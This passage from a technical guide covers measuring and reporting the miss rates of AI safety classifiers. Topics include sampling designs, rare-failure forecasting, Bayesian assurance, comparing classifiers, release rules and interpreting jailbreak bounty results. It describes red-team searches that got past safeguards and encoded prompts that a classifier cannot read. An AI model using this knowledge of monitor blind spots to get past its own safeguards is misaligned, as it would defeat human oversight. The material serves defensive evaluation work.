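Suppose the low band holds 98 harmful exchanges, and the second classifier marks 1% of the band (9,800 exchanges) as suspicious, including 88 of the harmful ones. The team draws 1,000 exchanges, half from the suspicious group and half from the rest. Compared with drawing all 1,000 at random from the whole band, this reduces the standard error of the estimated number of misses from 310 to 145, and the chance of finding no harmful exchanges from 90% to about 1%.

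Targeted sampling is therefore good for finding misses in the band, but it makes showing that there are none harder. With about 500 draws for the other 970,200 exchanges, each exchange drawn from that group has a weight of about 1,940. If reviewers find nothing harmful, the upper bound is about three times the largest weight, or 5,800 misses, compared with 2,930 for the original random sample. To get a smaller upper bound from the same labels, the team would have to assume that the second classifier overlooks few of the remaining misses, and the sample contains hardly any evidence for that.

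The team can limit the largest weight by giving every item a minimum chance of selection, as Pinterest does. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest mixing the targeted sampling with a share δ of random sampling, so that others can reuse the labels for different measures. This also caps every weight at 1/δ times its value under random sampling. The largest weight can at most double with a δ of 0.5, but with a δ of 0.1 it can be ten times as high, and so can the upper bound on the miss rate when no misses are found.

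This minimum also determines how many reviews a guarantee requires. For the 20% bound in example B, three times the largest weight must not exceed 40, so every low-band exchange needs at least a 7.5% chance of review, which again takes 73,400 reviews. The team can use a second score to add reviews where misses are likely, but can use it to replace the random reviews only if they are willing to trust it.

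An adaptive design updates the sampling as labels arrive. Marchant and Rubinstein label items in small batches. After each batch, they use a statistical model to re-estimate how likely each item is to be positive, and they sample the next batch according to those estimates. To measure misses most precisely, their formula makes an item's chance of selection proportional to the square root of its probability of being harmful, so an item that is 100 times as likely to be harmful should be ten times as likely to be drawn. Each label keeps the weight from the batch in which its item was drawn, so the estimate stays sound as the sampling changes.

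They tested the design on seven datasets, repeating each experiment 1,000 times. One dataset contained 53,753 pairs of product records, of which about one in 1,075 described the same product. On this dataset, the average squared error in F1 was at least ten times as high with random and simple stratified sampling as with methods that sampled likely positives more often. The adaptive design was best or tied for best on six of the seven datasets after 2,000 labels. It improved little on fixed targeted sampling when the classifier's scores were already accurate, and random sampling was competitive when positives were common.

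These experiments measured how close the estimates came to the true F1, not how often an upper bound held. The proposed confidence regions use the sample variance, so for a miss rate they have zero width if the sample contains no misses. Adaptive sampling may make such a sample more likely, because each batch without misses from some part of the traffic leads the model to sample that part less. The theory allows the minimum chance of selection to shrink towards zero as labels accumulate, but a team that needs an upper bound should keep it fixed.

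### Extrapolating to failures too rare to observe

Counting misses uses only one bit of information per prompt, although an attack that fails may have come close to succeeding. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such near-failures to predict what will happen when a model receives many more queries than its developers tested. Because a model's answers vary, even a query that usually produces a refusal has some probability of producing a given harmful behaviour. Their method works as follows:

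1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of the behaviour, either from the model's own output probabilities or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score at least ψ.
4. To predict the worst of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert ψ back to a probability.

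The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel.

In their main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability of a specific harmful answer among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The other forecasts were far enough off to bring the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores rather than only the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

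The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. A 95% upper bound should be too low at most 5% of the time, so these forecasts cannot replace one. The authors list uncertainty estimates as future work.

For a system protected by an output classifier, evaluators could define the behaviour as a harmful answer that the classifier doesn't flag. They would sample many answers to each attack and estimate how often this happens. An attack that succeeds once in 200 attempts then provides evidence even if its first answer was blocked. Jones and colleagues point out that evaluators can reduce this sampling by stopping early on queries that clearly won't be among the top ten.

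A similar extrapolation could use the classifier's scores. Suppose a classifier that scores prompts on a log-odds scale catches all 300 harmful prompts. The tenth-lowest score is 4 units above the threshold, and the lowest is 2 units above it. Between those two scores, the share of prompts scoring at or below a given level falls from 10 in 300 to 1 in 300. If it falls tenfold again over the next 2 units, about 1 prompt in 3,000, or 0.033%, will score below the threshold. That forecast is 30 times lower than the exact bound of 1%. Jones and colleagues did not test this method on classifier scores, so there is no measured error rate for such forecasts.

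The main danger is a separate kind of failure that doesn't follow the same line as the other scores. If 0.5% of harmful prompts use an encoding the classifier can't read and receive very low scores, a test of 300 prompts has a 22% chance of including none of them. The 300 scores would then support the forecast of 0.033%, and the ten lowest would show no sign of a problem, even though the true miss rate would be at least 0.5%.

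Jones and colleagues also caution that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, and that a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the straight line applies. They studied deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test, with queries from the same source, whereas attackers who adapt to the model would change that source. The forecast is most useful for deciding where to test next, since a steep rise towards the threshold for one kind of prompt is a reason to collect more prompts of that kind.

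### Using evidence from before the test

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and self-driving cars also need to demonstrate very low failure rates from tests with few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference lets them use other evidence, such as the design process, while stating only the part of the prior they can defend. The calculation then covers every prior consistent with that part and gives the least favourable answer.

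Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give a formula that also fits a classifier. Suppose the team is confident to degree θ, before the test, that the miss rate is at most a low goal ε. It wants to claim that the rate is at most u, which is higher than ε. With no misses in n prompts, the worst prior puts probability θ at exactly ε and the rest just above u. The probability that the claim is true is then at least

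θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − u)^n]

The next table applies it to a goal of 0.1% and a limit of 1%.

| Confidence before the test that the goal is met | Prompts without a miss needed for 95% confidence in the limit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |

The exact bound requires 299 prompts in every case, although its 95% has a different meaning. If θ, the confidence before the test, were already 95%, the team wouldn't need any prompts, so the evidence behind θ has to be as open to scrutiny as the test itself. For self-driving cars, 90% confidence that they meet a goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers reduces the required distance without a fatality from 275 million miles to 69 million. With 10% confidence, the required distance increases to 476 million miles. In both cases, no amount of testing can support a bound below the goal.

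A single failure can remove the advantage of prior confidence. After one fatality, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.9 billion miles to support a bound of about four fatalities per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion. Salako and Muhammad (2025) show in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that for some prior beliefs, no number of later successes is enough once the software has failed. They consider this appropriate because the assessor has no evidence against the unfavourable possibilities that remain.

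In 1997, Littlewood and Wright found that after developers fix a failure, it is more conservative to keep the whole test record, including the failure, and assume the repair changed nothing than to restart the test from zero. In one example, the software needs 4,602 successful runs if it never fails and 9,229 runs in total if it fails once. The second number is more than twice the first, so restarting after that one failure never requires more runs than keeping the record.

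That result depends on the goal, which was a high probability of no failures in a set number of future runs. A 95% upper bound of 1% on a miss rate requires 299 prompts with no misses or 473 with one miss, which is less than twice as many. If the classifier misses the 50th prompt, the team needs 423 more prompts if it keeps the record but only 299 if it restarts. If the classifier misses the 250th, keeping the record requires 223 more. A cautious team that has fixed the cause of a miss can use whichever number is larger. It should decide on this rule before the test and leave the missed prompt out of any new set, since the repair probably used it.

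### A retrained classifier is a new system

Developers retrain classifiers often, and a clean record for the old version doesn't prove anything about the new one, because retraining may fix one kind of miss and introduce another. Zhao and colleagues treat a thoroughly retrained component as a significant change, and ask how much of the earlier evidence still applies. Their answer depends on a second judgement, φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old.

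Suppose the old classifier caught all 83 prompts it needed in the last row of the table above, and the team again wants 95% confidence in a 1% limit. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further prompts. At 99%, the formula requires 24, and at 80% it requires 218. The 218 is well above the old version's 83 because the team now claims only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, rather than 90% confidence in the new version's own quality.

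More evidence about the old version can even increase the number of prompts the new version needs. If the old version had caught 1,000 out of 1,000 prompts and φ were still 80%, the new version would need 298. Under the worst prior, the old version may have been almost perfect while the new one isn't, and a long clean record makes that more likely.

Old evidence counts for less in a later model. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, study a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions. They assume 80% prior confidence in a low failure rate in each season and 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence that the car meets the safety limit is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it only to 89.9%, and the benefit levels off as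 more are added. In this example, the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues count retraining as a change of context, but they keep the car's software fixed and leave software changes to future work. Comparing weather records gives some basis for judging how two seasons differ. A φ of 99% is harder to justify for two versions of a neural network. Running both versions on the same harmful prompts can reveal a decline, but results on prompts used in retraining are a poor guide to performance on new ones. Even if both versions catch the same few hundred prompts, their miss rates could still differ by around 1 percentage point. The safest approach is to use the old record to help choose the size of a fresh test, and to base the claim on the exact bound from that test.

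Staged release is another way to collect evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to start with limited exposure and extend it as the record of safe operation grows. Unlike a car crash, a classifier's miss leaves no obvious trace, so a month without known misses is evidence only about the exchanges that someone reviewed.

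## Writing up the result and comparing classifiers

To use a miss rate, readers need to know which harmful items it covers and how many of them the evaluators tested. The template below puts the counts first so that readers can compute a different interval or combine the result with a later test. They also won't have to work out the size of the test from rounded percentages, as they do with the Gemini probes.

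### A reporting template

| Entry | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2 misses among 300 harmful prompts | 400 caught, after review of all 2,000 flagged exchanges; 3 misses in 900 of 18,000 middle-band exchanges; 0 in 1,000 of 980,000 low-band exchanges |
| Estimated miss rate | 0.67% | 13% |
| Population | Harmful prompts of the kinds collected | All harmful exchanges in one day's traffic |
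| How evaluators found the harmful items | Collected them without using the classifier | Read every flagged exchange and a random sample of each unflagged band |
| Prompt families | 300, with one prompt each | Unknown, since one user may account for several exchanges |
| Upper bound | 2.1% | 90% |
| Method | Exact, one-sided 95% | Exact in each band, one-sided 95%, error divided equally |
| Largest weight with no observed miss | All weights are equal | 980 (low band) |
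| Estimate with one more miss at the largest weight | 1.0% | 72% |
| Not covered by the interval | Wrong labels, other kinds of prompt, repeated attempts | Wrong labels, other days, related exchanges |

A real report would also name the classifier's version, its threshold and the data used to set that threshold. For example A, the entries fit into a short paragraph:

> The classifier missed 2 of 300 harmful prompts (0.67%). With 95% confidence, its miss rate on prompts of this kind is at most 2.1% (exact one-sided bound). The evaluators collected the prompts without using the classifier, and no two were variants of the same original. The bound does not account for wrong labels, kinds of prompt not in the test, or attackers who try repeatedly.

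Example B needs more explanation:

> The classifier flagged 2,000 of the day's 1,000,000 exchanges, and reviewers judged 400 of these harmful. They also found 3 harmful exchanges among 900 from the middle score band and none among 1,000 from the low band. The estimated miss rate is 13%, but it could be as high as 90% (one-sided 95% bound). Each low-band exchange they read represents 980 in that band, so a single harmful one would have raised the estimate to 72%.

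A summary of example B shouldn't quote the 13% alone. If there is room for only one sentence, the writer could report that the review was too small to show whether the classifier misses a small or a large share of harmful traffic.

The next table corrects some common sentences.

| Faulty | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "The classifier has a 0% miss rate." | "The classifier missed none of 300 harmful prompts, so its miss rate is at most 1.0% (one-sided 95% bound)." |
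| "The miss rate is 0.67% ± 0.92%." | "The classifier missed 2 of 300 prompts (0.67%, exact 95% interval 0.08% to 2.4%)." |
| "There is a 95% chance that the miss rate is below 2.1%." | "If the miss rate were above 2.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would show two misses or fewer." |
| "The classifier caught all 300 attacks." (The prompts are ten versions of 30 originals.) | "The classifier caught all ten versions of 30 attacks. Counting each attack once, the upper bound is 9.5%." |
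| "There is no significant difference, so the classifiers are equally good." | "Five prompts got past only the old classifier and one got past only the new one. That is too few to show which misses more." |

### What official guidance covers

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a document on statistical models for AI evaluations. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. An estimate of the second needs a wider interval because it depends on which questions happened to be in the benchmark. In Example A, the miss rate on the 300 prompts tested is 0.67%, and the 2.1% bound applies to the miss rate on similar prompts.

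According to NIST, no single formula suits every evaluation, so evaluators should choose a statistical model explicitly and disclose its assumptions. NIST demonstrates a kind of regression model that can narrow the intervals but requires more assumptions. The demonstration uses capability benchmarks, on which models make far more errors than a good safety classifier does, and NIST's announcement contains no advice on rare errors.

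NIST drafted voluntary practices for benchmark tests, including a section on analysing and reporting results, and invited comments on the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results" and supports its practice of qualifying claims. The Princeton researchers want NIST to recommend reporting worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures alongside the average.

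*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that third-party evaluators calculate whether a test has enough items for its purpose and check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample. However, its scope excludes interpreting results and testing safeguards. NIST's later draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), covers a different kind of study, which measures how much AI helps people carry out tasks.

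### Printing or suppressing figures based on few misses

Some evaluators leave out figures that depend on very few events. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI model will read. Besides the miss rate, Biswas measured severity, which is how confidently a detector rated its missed attacks as harmless. Severity is the average of one minus the detector's attack score across those misses. Biswas left out the severity and its interval when a detector missed fewer than ten attacks of a given kind.

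In the main comparison, the rule removed one figure, the severity for the larger version of the detector Prompt-Guard-2, which missed 4 of 396 jailbreak prompts. Biswas still printed the miss rate as 1.0%, with a bootstrap interval of 0.3% to 2.0%. That interval is too narrow, since the exact one is 0.3% to 2.6%. The severity that was left out, however, was hardly uncertain. A miss was any attack with a score below about 0.004, so the severity had to be about 0.996 or higher, however many attacks the detector missed.

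Leaving figures out can also distort a summary. Biswas writes that severity stayed between 0.99 and 1.00 while the miss rate ranged from 0.01 to 0.97 over the same results, but the 0.01 miss rate comes from the only result without a severity figure.

Suppressing miss rates based on fewer than ten misses would remove most results for good classifiers, including examples A and B. It would also remove both 0 misses in 6 prompts and 0 in 6,000, although their upper bounds are 39% and 0.05%. The argument for suppression is that readers copy percentages without their intervals and are tempted to rank classifiers by chance differences when a table has many small groups.

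It is better to print the counts and the upper bound every time, and to omit only the observed percentage when a group is tiny. Readers are unlikely to mistake "1 of 11, upper bound 36%" for a precise result. When an average, such as mean severity, would cover only a few misses, evaluators can list the individual values instead.

### Two classifiers on the same prompts

Suppose the classifier in example A is meant to replace an older one, and the team runs both on the same 300 prompts. The old classifier misses 6 and the new one misses 2.

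| | New classifier caught | New classifier missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier caught | 293 | 1 |
| Old classifier missed | 5 | 1 |

Only the six prompts on which the classifiers disagree help to show which is better. If both had the same miss rate, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's exact test calculates how often six tosses would split at least as unevenly as five to one:

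p = 2 × [C(6, 0) + C(6, 1)] / 2^6 = 2 × 7/64 = 0.22

The factor of 2 allows for an uneven split in either direction. Two equally good classifiers that disagreed on six prompts would therefore produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. The next table shows the smallest split that meets this standard.

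| Prompts missed only by the better classifier | Prompts missed only by the worse one | p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.04 |

If neither classifier missed more than five prompts, the difference can't be significant. Even a real threefold difference is hard to detect with 300 prompts. If each kind of disagreement is truly as common as in the example, a new test of 300 prompts has only about a 20% chance of giving p below 0.05. The team would need about 950 prompts to raise that chance to 80%.

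To decide whether to replace the old classifier, the team may only need to know how much worse the new one could be. The increase in the miss rate can't be larger than the share of prompts that only the new classifier misses. There was 1 such prompt among the 300 tested, which gives an exact one-sided 95% upper bound of 1.6% on this share. The team can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the new miss rate is at most 1.6 percentage points above the old one.

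For a fair comparison, the two classifiers' thresholds should produce about the same false alarm rate. The test also assumes that the prompts are independent. If all five prompts that only the old classifier missed are versions of one original, the team has seen just one family that only the old classifier missed and one that only the new classifier missed. To repeat the comparison, other researchers need both classifiers' results for every prompt, since the two miss totals don't show how many misses the classifiers share.

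A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two systems perform equally well. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compared a model with and without classifiers on real traffic. The refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with them, or about 19 more refusals per 5,000 conversations, which Anthropic described as not statistically significant in a sample of that size. A year later, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* listed the same 0.38-point increase among the old system's drawbacks.

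### Overlapping intervals

Many readers compare classifiers by checking whether their intervals overlap, which is too strict a test when the samples are separate. If two 95% intervals of equal width just touch, the estimates are 3.92 standard errors apart, 1.96 for each interval. The standard error of the difference is 1.41 times that of a single estimate, so the difference is 2.77 times its standard error. This gives a p-value of about 0.006, far below 0.05.

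If both classifiers ran on the same prompts, their intervals aren't enough to compare them, because the comparison also depends on how many misses they share. Suppose the old classifier misses 10 of 300 prompts and the new one misses 4. The exact intervals, 1.6% to 6.0% and 0.4% to 3.4%, overlap, and they are the same however many misses the classifiers share. If the old classifier also missed all four prompts the new one missed, then six prompts were missed only by the old classifier and none only by the new one, and p is 0.03. If they share no misses, the counts are ten and four, and p is 0.18.

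Non-overlapping intervals can also mislead if the method makes them too narrow. If one classifier misses 0 of 300 prompts and another misses 4 of them, the percentile bootstrap gives intervals of 0% to 0% and 0.3% to 2.7%. These don't overlap, but McNemar's test gives a p-value of at least 0.12.

To find out whether the detectors mostly miss weak attacks, Biswas ran 210 injections against two language models. Against the larger model, 38% of the attacks that the detector ProtectAI-v2 had missed succeeded, compared with 46% of those it had caught. Because the intervals for these two rates overlap, Biswas concludes that the detectors let working and failing attacks through at the same rate. But with 143 missed and 67 caught attacks, an approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 22 percentage points lower for missed attacks to 6 points higher. The data are compatible with equal success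 rates, but also with a strong tendency to miss the weaker attacks.

### Release rules

Suppose a company will release a model only if its classifier's miss rate is at most 1%. With 300 independent prompts, applying that limit to the observed rate allows up to three misses, while applying it to the one-sided 95% upper bound allows none.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing if the observed rate must be at most 1% | Chance of passing if the upper bound must be at most 1% |
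|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | over 99% | 74% |
| 0.3% | 99% | 41% |
| 1% | 65% | 5% |
| 2% | 15% | 0.2% |

If the limit applies to the observed rate, uncertainty puts the people whom a miss could harm at risk, because a classifier with twice the permitted miss rate has about a one-in-seven chance of passing the test. If the limit applies to the upper bound, the burden falls on the developer and its customers, because a good classifier can fail. The developer must then pay for more prompts, delay the release or lower the threshold, and a lower threshold means more false alarms for ordinary users.

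The two rules also give developers different incentives. A limit on the observed rate favors small tests, because a classifier with a 2% miss rate has a 55% chance of missing none of 30 prompts and therefore passing. Zero misses in 30 prompts gives an upper bound of 9.5%, so under a limit on the upper bound, the developer can pass only by testing more. When a miss could cause serious harm, the upper bound is the better basis for a release decision, because the developer is the one who can reduce the uncertainty.

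A company can also allow for an inconclusive result. In a test of 300 prompts, no misses would justify release, and seven or more would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is above 1%. With one to six misses, the company would either restrict the release or test further, under a plan that accounts for the classifier's second chance to pass.

### Successes per attack attempt

These rules assume that evaluators sampled the harmful prompts, but developers also pay people to search for ways past a classifier, and those results need different treatment. The first two rows below come from Anthropic's 2025 post and the rest from Cunningham and colleagues. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets detailed answers to all the test questions, while a high-risk vulnerability needs to do so for only six of the eight.

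| System | Attempts | Effort | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | – | 183 participants, over 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| 2025 public demo | Over 300,000 chats | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours | 4 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Previous generation, tested again for the 2026 paper | 695,000 queries | – | 13 high-risk vulnerabilities |
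| 2026, single classifier | 226,000 queries | – | 2 high-risk vulnerabilities |
| 2026, two-stage system | 569,000 queries | – | 5 high-risk vulnerabilities |
| 2026, production system | 198,000 queries | About 1,736 hours | 1 high-risk vulnerability |

Anthropic expresses the last result as 0.005 per thousand queries. This does not mean that the classifier stops 99.9995% of attacks, and putting a binomial interval around that figure would be a mistake, because a tester's queries are steps in a search, not separate draws from a population like the prompts in a sampled test. A tester may fail hundreds of times while developing one successful attack, which may then work almost every time.

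The denominator also depends on how testers search. A tester who automates the search and sends twice as many useless queries will halve the rate per query, even though the system hasn't changed. The public demo's one universal jailbreak could equally be reported as 1 in 300,000 chats or 1 in 339 participants. Only 339 of the demo's 13,960 users got past the first question.

Success doesn't come at a steady rate either. Nobody passed all eight levels of the demo in its first five days, but four participants did in the last two. If the chats were spread evenly over the week, a team that stopped after five days would have seen no successes in about 214,000 chats. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 0.014 per thousand, but the observed rate over the last two days would have been 0.047 per thousand.

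Results also depend on who is searching. Nobody in the bounty programme for the two-stage system found a universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues note that expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

These totals are also weak evidence for ranking the systems. The production system has the lowest rate, 1 in 198,000 compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. But if the two systems were equally vulnerable, the production system would account for at most one of the fourteen discoveries about 15% of the time, even assuming every query was an independent draw. The systems also protected different models in these tests, and the questions and bounties changed before the test of the two-stage system.

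Anthropic's 2025 work included a test of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts, for which a proportion does make sense. The classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Anthropic computed the 95% error bars from binomial standard errors and a normal approximation, which is the Wald method. With about 440 successful jailbreaks, the Wald and exact intervals both run from about 4.0% to 4.8%, so the choice of method hardly matters. But if many of the prompts use the same attack, both intervals are too narrow.

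A report on an adversarial search should describe the effort and the findings. For the production system, it could read: "In about 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries, testers found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak." The time to the first success reflects the effort a real attacker would need better than a rate per query does. But those 30 hours are a single observation, and a more skilled attacker might need far fewer.
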